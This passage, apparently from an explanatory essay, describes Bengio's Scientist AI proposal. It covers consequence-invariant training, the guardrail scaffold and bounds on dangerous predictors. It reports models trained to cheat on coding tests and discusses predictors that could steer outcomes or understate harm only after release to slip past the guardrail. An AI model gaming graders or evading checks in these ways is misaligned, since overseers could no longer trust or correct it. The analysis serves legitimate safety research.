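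The choice of reward may still affect how strongly a model follows its grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. In a test of coding style, switching the grader's supposed preference moved the original model's choices by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating model's by 86. With another open model, Kimi K2.5, the figure rose from 2 points to 15. A reward that is easy to cheat can therefore do damage beyond the tasks on which the model learned to cheat. This is a reason to prefer raters and tests that are hard to fool, whether they judge truth, approval or results.

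## Scientist AI: a predictor trained without regard to its effects

A chatbot learns to please its grader because its training rewards the effect its answers have on the grader. Better graders would help, but Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, wants to keep the effects of answers out of training altogether. His non-profit institute, LawZero, is developing a system called Scientist AI. LawZero opened in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

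The system has two main parts. The predictor takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and gives the probability that it is true. The scaffold is ordinary program code that sends questions to the predictor and selects which answers to release. Bengio and colleagues argue formally that a predictor trained in their way is very unlikely to develop goals of its own. They don't make this claim about the scaffold, which may take consequences into account.

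LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also has to predict the results. He can ensure his prediction is accurate by forecasting a defeat and then playing badly. A reward for being right gives him an incentive to do this, as it did for the bank-run forecaster.

### Separating facts from claims

People often write to persuade or deceive, and a model trained to continue their text can learn to do the same. LawZero would therefore rewrite the text before training, a step it calls contextualisation. A program would keep direct measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems as facts, and turn everything else into a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the claim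 is false. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with flat-Earth text. An ordinary language model trained on it would say that the Earth is flat, but a predictor trained on the rewritten records would only learn more about the people who say so.

The predictor still has to judge which claims are true. Whenever a source claims something, training makes the predictor consider the truth of the claim as one possible reason why the source made it. Suppose it starts with a 5% probability that a bank is insolvent. A certain newspaper would report insolvency 80% of the time if the bank were insolvent and 10% of the time if it were sound. After such a report, the probability is

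0.05 × 0.8 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30%.

A second newspaper that copied the first would add no evidence. The predictor is trained to give the probabilities that follow in this way from a fixed dataset and a broad starting assumption that favours simple explanations. Statisticians call these probabilities the Bayesian posterior. They can be wrong if the data are poor, but they don't depend on what anyone wants to hear. Training starts from a network with random weights, because an existing language model would already have learned to imitate people.

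Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but don't provide a finished method. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, and Bengio answered that the predictor's statements might drift in meaning. For example, if "the bank is insolvent" came to mean "an expert would say the bank is insolvent", the predictor would be imitating people again. Bengio thinks this shouldn't happen and proposes tests for it, but can't completely rule it out.

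### What consequence-invariant training forbids

In consequence-invariant training, developers never adjust or select a system based on the effects of its released answers. Bengio and colleagues apply this to the formula that measures the predictor's error, the rule that updates the predictor, and the choice of which saved version to keep. None of these may favour or penalise a predictor because of what its released answers caused, what someone predicts they will cause, or what someone wants them to cause.

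A developer therefore may not

- reward answers because users liked them or did well by following them
- adjust the predictor according to its errors on events that its own answers may have changed
- keep whichever saved version made the fewest errors after release
- train the predictor to reduce the errors it can expect to make after release.

The last three would reward only accuracy, but the newspaper paid its bank-run forecaster for accuracy after release. The ban also covers well-meant rewards. A developer may not train the predictor to prefer harmless outcomes, because the predictor would then have a stake in outcomes.

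Developers may still record what happens after release and include it in the data for a later training run. The effects of a model's predictions can enter training this way, as they would if the cancer centre retrained its model on the deaths that followed its first forecasts. A predictor that models causes could in principle infer what had happened if the records included the forecast and the change of treatment, but it would probably repeat the mistake if they included only the deaths.

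The ban covers only explicit signals, so Bengio and colleagues add a mathematical condition. It concerns pairs of possible futures that follow from the same past and were equally likely in advance, such as a coin landing heads or tails. Training is consequence-invariant if swapping the two futures makes no difference to it, so that it is as likely to produce any change in a predictor as the mirror image of that change.

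In the paper's example, a marker moves one step at a time along a line of whole numbers. The predictor announces the chance that the next step will be to the right, and announcing any figure from 25% to 75% makes that figure accurate. A predictor could therefore steer the marker to +10 by announcing 75% when the marker is to the left of +10 and 25% when it is to the right. All its forecasts would be accurate, so checking them wouldn't reveal the steering. But a consequence-invariant predictor must treat left and right alike. Whatever chance it gives a step to the right at −5, it must give a step to the left at +5, so it can't steer towards +10 from both places.

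It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist. They also require the symmetry only of the training process, because a half-trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. An outsider would struggle to check the condition by watching a predictor's behaviour.

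### Forecasting its own effects

To be useful in the bank example, the predictor has to account for how forecasts can frighten depositors. It therefore learns to answer questions such as "If the newspaper printed 90%, how likely would a run be?" In this question, the printed figure is an intervention, meaning that something outside the predictor has set it. A reader who trusted the newspaper and found a forecast of 90% in it would take that as evidence that the bank was already in trouble. But a figure set at 90% regardless of the facts would not be evidence about the bank's past, and would affect only what depositors did next.

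In the bank example, the right answer is 94.6% if the newspaper prints 100%. Training scores the predictor on how well each answer matches the posterior. Its score doesn't improve if the newspaper prints one figure rather than another, so it can forecast the panic that a printed 100% would cause without having an incentive to cause it. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, which describes only the world in which nobody reads its answer, the predictor can also describe worlds in which people do.

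These answers may be hard to learn, because most of the questions are about announcements that nobody has made. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the data. Fornasiere and colleagues call the accuracy of such answers an open problem. The predictor also won't look for the missing evidence. If two theories fit the past data equally well, it is meant to average their predictions rather than seek an experiment that would decide between them.

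The scaffold then has to release one figure, and it looks for self-consistent forecasts. For the bank, these are 10%, 60% and 90%. The scaffold may choose among them only by explicit criteria that people have audited. One permitted criterion is the lowest predicted chance of harm, which would select 10%.

If no forecast is self-consistent, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. This would be a bad rule in the intensive-care unit described earlier, because the closest forecast there is 70%, and patients given that forecast don't get the extra care that would save most of them. To avoid this, the designers would have to program the scaffold to take deaths into account as well as accuracy.

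### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold runs a check called the guardrail. It uses the predictor to estimate how likely a harmful event would be with and without the answer's release. The designers decide which events count as harmful. If releasing the answer would raise the probability of harm too much, the scaffold instead returns a symbol meaning "no prediction". LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

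Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the designers set the limit at a doubling of the odds, the scaffold would withhold an answer that raised the chance of harm from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. But it would release one that raised the chance from 30% to 40%, because the odds would rise only from 0.43 to 0.67. Designers who care about how many people are harmed would need an additional limit.

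The system as a whole therefore takes its effects into account, and Bengio and colleagues describe the guardrailed predictor as "intentionally consequence-sensitive". The predictor forecasts effects and reports them, and the scaffold acts on those forecasts. But the scaffold can only choose among self-consistent answers or stay silent. It can't change a storm forecast from 60% to 40% to keep a road clear. Courts give doctors roughly the same latitude, sometimes allowing them to withhold a truth that would injure a patient.

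The design assumes that silence is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say the limit needs separate analysis where silence is dangerous, as it could be before a storm. The guardrail also depends on the predictor's estimates of harm, so it could let dangerous answers through if the predictor kept underestimating harm.

### Why a dangerous predictor should be rare

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. One such harm is an AI system escaping human control. They argue that such harms require many misjudgments that fit together, that very few predictors would make all of them, and that training doesn't search for the ones that would.

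In the 2025 talk, Bengio illustrated the second step with the board game Go. If about one move in 100 is good enough at each turn, and winning takes about 100 such moves, random play wins with a probability of about 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. A program picked at random would also be very unlikely to play Go well.

The paper makes a similar calculation for a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Suppose severe harm to 100 users would require the predictor to pass 100 dangerous replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

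Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and its assumption that the errors are independent is doubtful. A predictor that generally underestimated the harm of flattery could make all 10,000 errors because of that one fault. If one predictor in 1,000 had the fault, at least one in 1,000 would be dangerous. The paper's theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that dangerous predictors may be much more common if predictors easily make the kind of error that causes harm. The argument is therefore much stronger for harms that require many unrelated mistakes than for harms that one broad mistake could cause.

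The theorem compares predictors that are equally far from the training target. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error before training, when the networks are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training raises that share. Then, at every stage of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The proof only has to average over the levels of error, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Consequence-invariant training is the reason to expect a small C, because the training signal does not favour predictors for being dangerous. Dangerous predictors could still become more common by accident, if they shared some feature that training favours.

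Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Developers could search for dangerous predictors at a given level of error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Developers also can't estimate R by sampling random networks and keeping the accurate ones, because a random network is almost never as accurate as a trained one.

The argument also assumes that the training target itself is safe behind the guardrail. Small effects could accumulate even if every answer passed the test. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds of harm by 1%, and the effects multiplied, the odds would rise about 21,000-fold. The argument further assumes that nobody rigs the data or the starting assumptions. The theorem measures harm by the posterior's predictions, so it doesn't cover dangers that the data fail to reveal.

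Bengio and colleagues exclude from their argument deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and the safety of agents built on the predictor. They also leave open what happens when several predictors interact, which matters because two rival oracles can shift each other's forecasts away from the intended answer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee" and says the institute is now working on extensions to agents.

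The paper reports no experiments. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate the main components at scale. For now, the closest evidence comes from the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, in which repeatedly copying the best performers led small learning systems to make their own future questions easier. This supports the ban on selecting predictors by their results after release, but it is only weak evidence of what a large predictor would learn.

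### Selection by developers and customers

The consequences of forecasts can also affect which predictors stay in use after training. Suppose several firms sell bank forecasts and customers choose the firm with the best record. A firm that said a bank run was certain would expect a better score than one that gave an honest 10%, so it would tend to win customers, even if no developer had rewarded exaggeration in training. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to let results after release shape the selection of future predictors, but that rule can't stop customers from comparing records.

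One round of selection adds limited risk. If a developer trains ten predictors independently and keeps one, that one is at most ten times as likely to be dangerous as a single predictor would be, however the developer chooses. This increase matters little if the original chance is one in a billion. But if each generation starts from the previous winner, the factors can multiply, and ten rounds could raise the chance by a factor of up to ten billion. So a market that keeps copying its most successful forecasters could undo the protection, even if every firm followed the training rules.

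### Goals that nobody rewarded

A predictor might also acquire a goal that its training never rewarded. Hudson and Treutlein pointed out that two oracles can perform identically on old data even if one ignores its own effects and the other takes them into account. Consequence-invariant training gives no reason to favour a predictor that takes its effects into account, but it doesn't guarantee one that ignores them.

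Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor with a harmful goal would have to understate the harm of its answers to get them past the guardrail. Training must include questions about harm, so these understatements would count as errors. This argument holds for questions that training covers, or for errors that appear during training. But a predictor that recognised when it was in use could answer the training questions correctly and understate harm only after release. The theorem allows for such predictors but assumes they are rare.

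Another safeguard is the explainer, a component that proposes intermediate statements for hard questions. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and uses them to reach its answer. People can read the statements, so a plan would be harder to conceal. But Bengio and colleagues concede that a network may hold beliefs it can't express in words, and that these could influence its answers.

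People can use a predictor that has no goals to pursue their own. It has to model schemers and manipulators to predict what they do, so a user could ask what a skilled manipulator would write next and then send that message. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest regulating access to the system and having a public version refuse questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a certain drug. These restrictions may be necessary, but they would also block many questions people ask advisors, including what a good doctor would do.

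### Choosing between answers that would come true

Heitzig warns that a system able to choose between self-consistent answers could learn to choose the ones that bring about results it prefers. In Scientist AI, the scaffold makes that choice by a fixed rule, so the predictor can't learn to make it. However, the designers have to find a rule that works in every case. Choosing the answer with the lowest predicted harm works in the bank example only if they have listed bank runs as a harm. They might not have listed the failure of one founder's startup, in which case the scaffold would need another way to choose between 10%, 80% and 90%.

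Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the answer that commits the least about the future. Heitzig proposes using the smallest strongly self-consistent set, a rule that leaves no room for discretion, but notes that the scaffold currently releases only one answer. He also suggests giving the guardrail a range of harm estimates, so that it could defer when uncertain instead of having to release or withhold an answer. Both rules still depend on the predictor's estimates of how people would react.

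### Advice that helps both sides

In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (October 2026), Mattsson, Berker and colleagues name Scientist AI as a prominent proposal for an oracle. They study conflicts between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither side can always work out its best strategy alone, and the attacker can solve any problem that the defender can. The AI system that advises them can't tell who is asking, so both sides can get the same advice.

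They prove that for a broad class of such conflicts, the system can't always give the defender enough information to find her best strategy without also giving the attacker enough to find his. This is because the attacker's best strategy is much easier to calculate once someone knows the defender's. In a simpler example, two people search for treasure that is in one of two places. Each gets half of it on average. If only one of them learns where it is, her average share rises to three quarters, but if both learn, each still gets half on average.

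This result limits what the guardrail can achieve, though it doesn't contradict the safety bound, because Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse. A doctor and a poisoner could ask the same question about a toxin, and if the system can't distinguish them, it must either refuse both or help both. More accurate forecasts wouldn't remove this conflict. Screening users or giving deliberately imperfect advice could help, but Mattsson and colleagues note that competition discourages developers from limiting how useful their systems are.

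They also give an example outside these pure conflicts, in which a well-meaning advisor makes the defender worse off. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without an advisor, he chooses a minor attack, which gives her a payoff of 2. The advisor publishes proof of her strength whenever she is strong, and the attacker then leaves her alone, which gives her 3. But when the advisor publishes nothing, he infers that she is weak and launches a major attack, which gives her −10. Her average payoff falls to −3.5.

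A guardrail that judges each answer separately could cause the same problem. It would release the proof of her strength because doing so lowers the predicted harm, so its silence at other times would reveal that she was weak. She would do better if the system never answered questions about her defences. The designers would have to adopt that rule before knowing the answer, and the attacker would have to know that they had adopted it.
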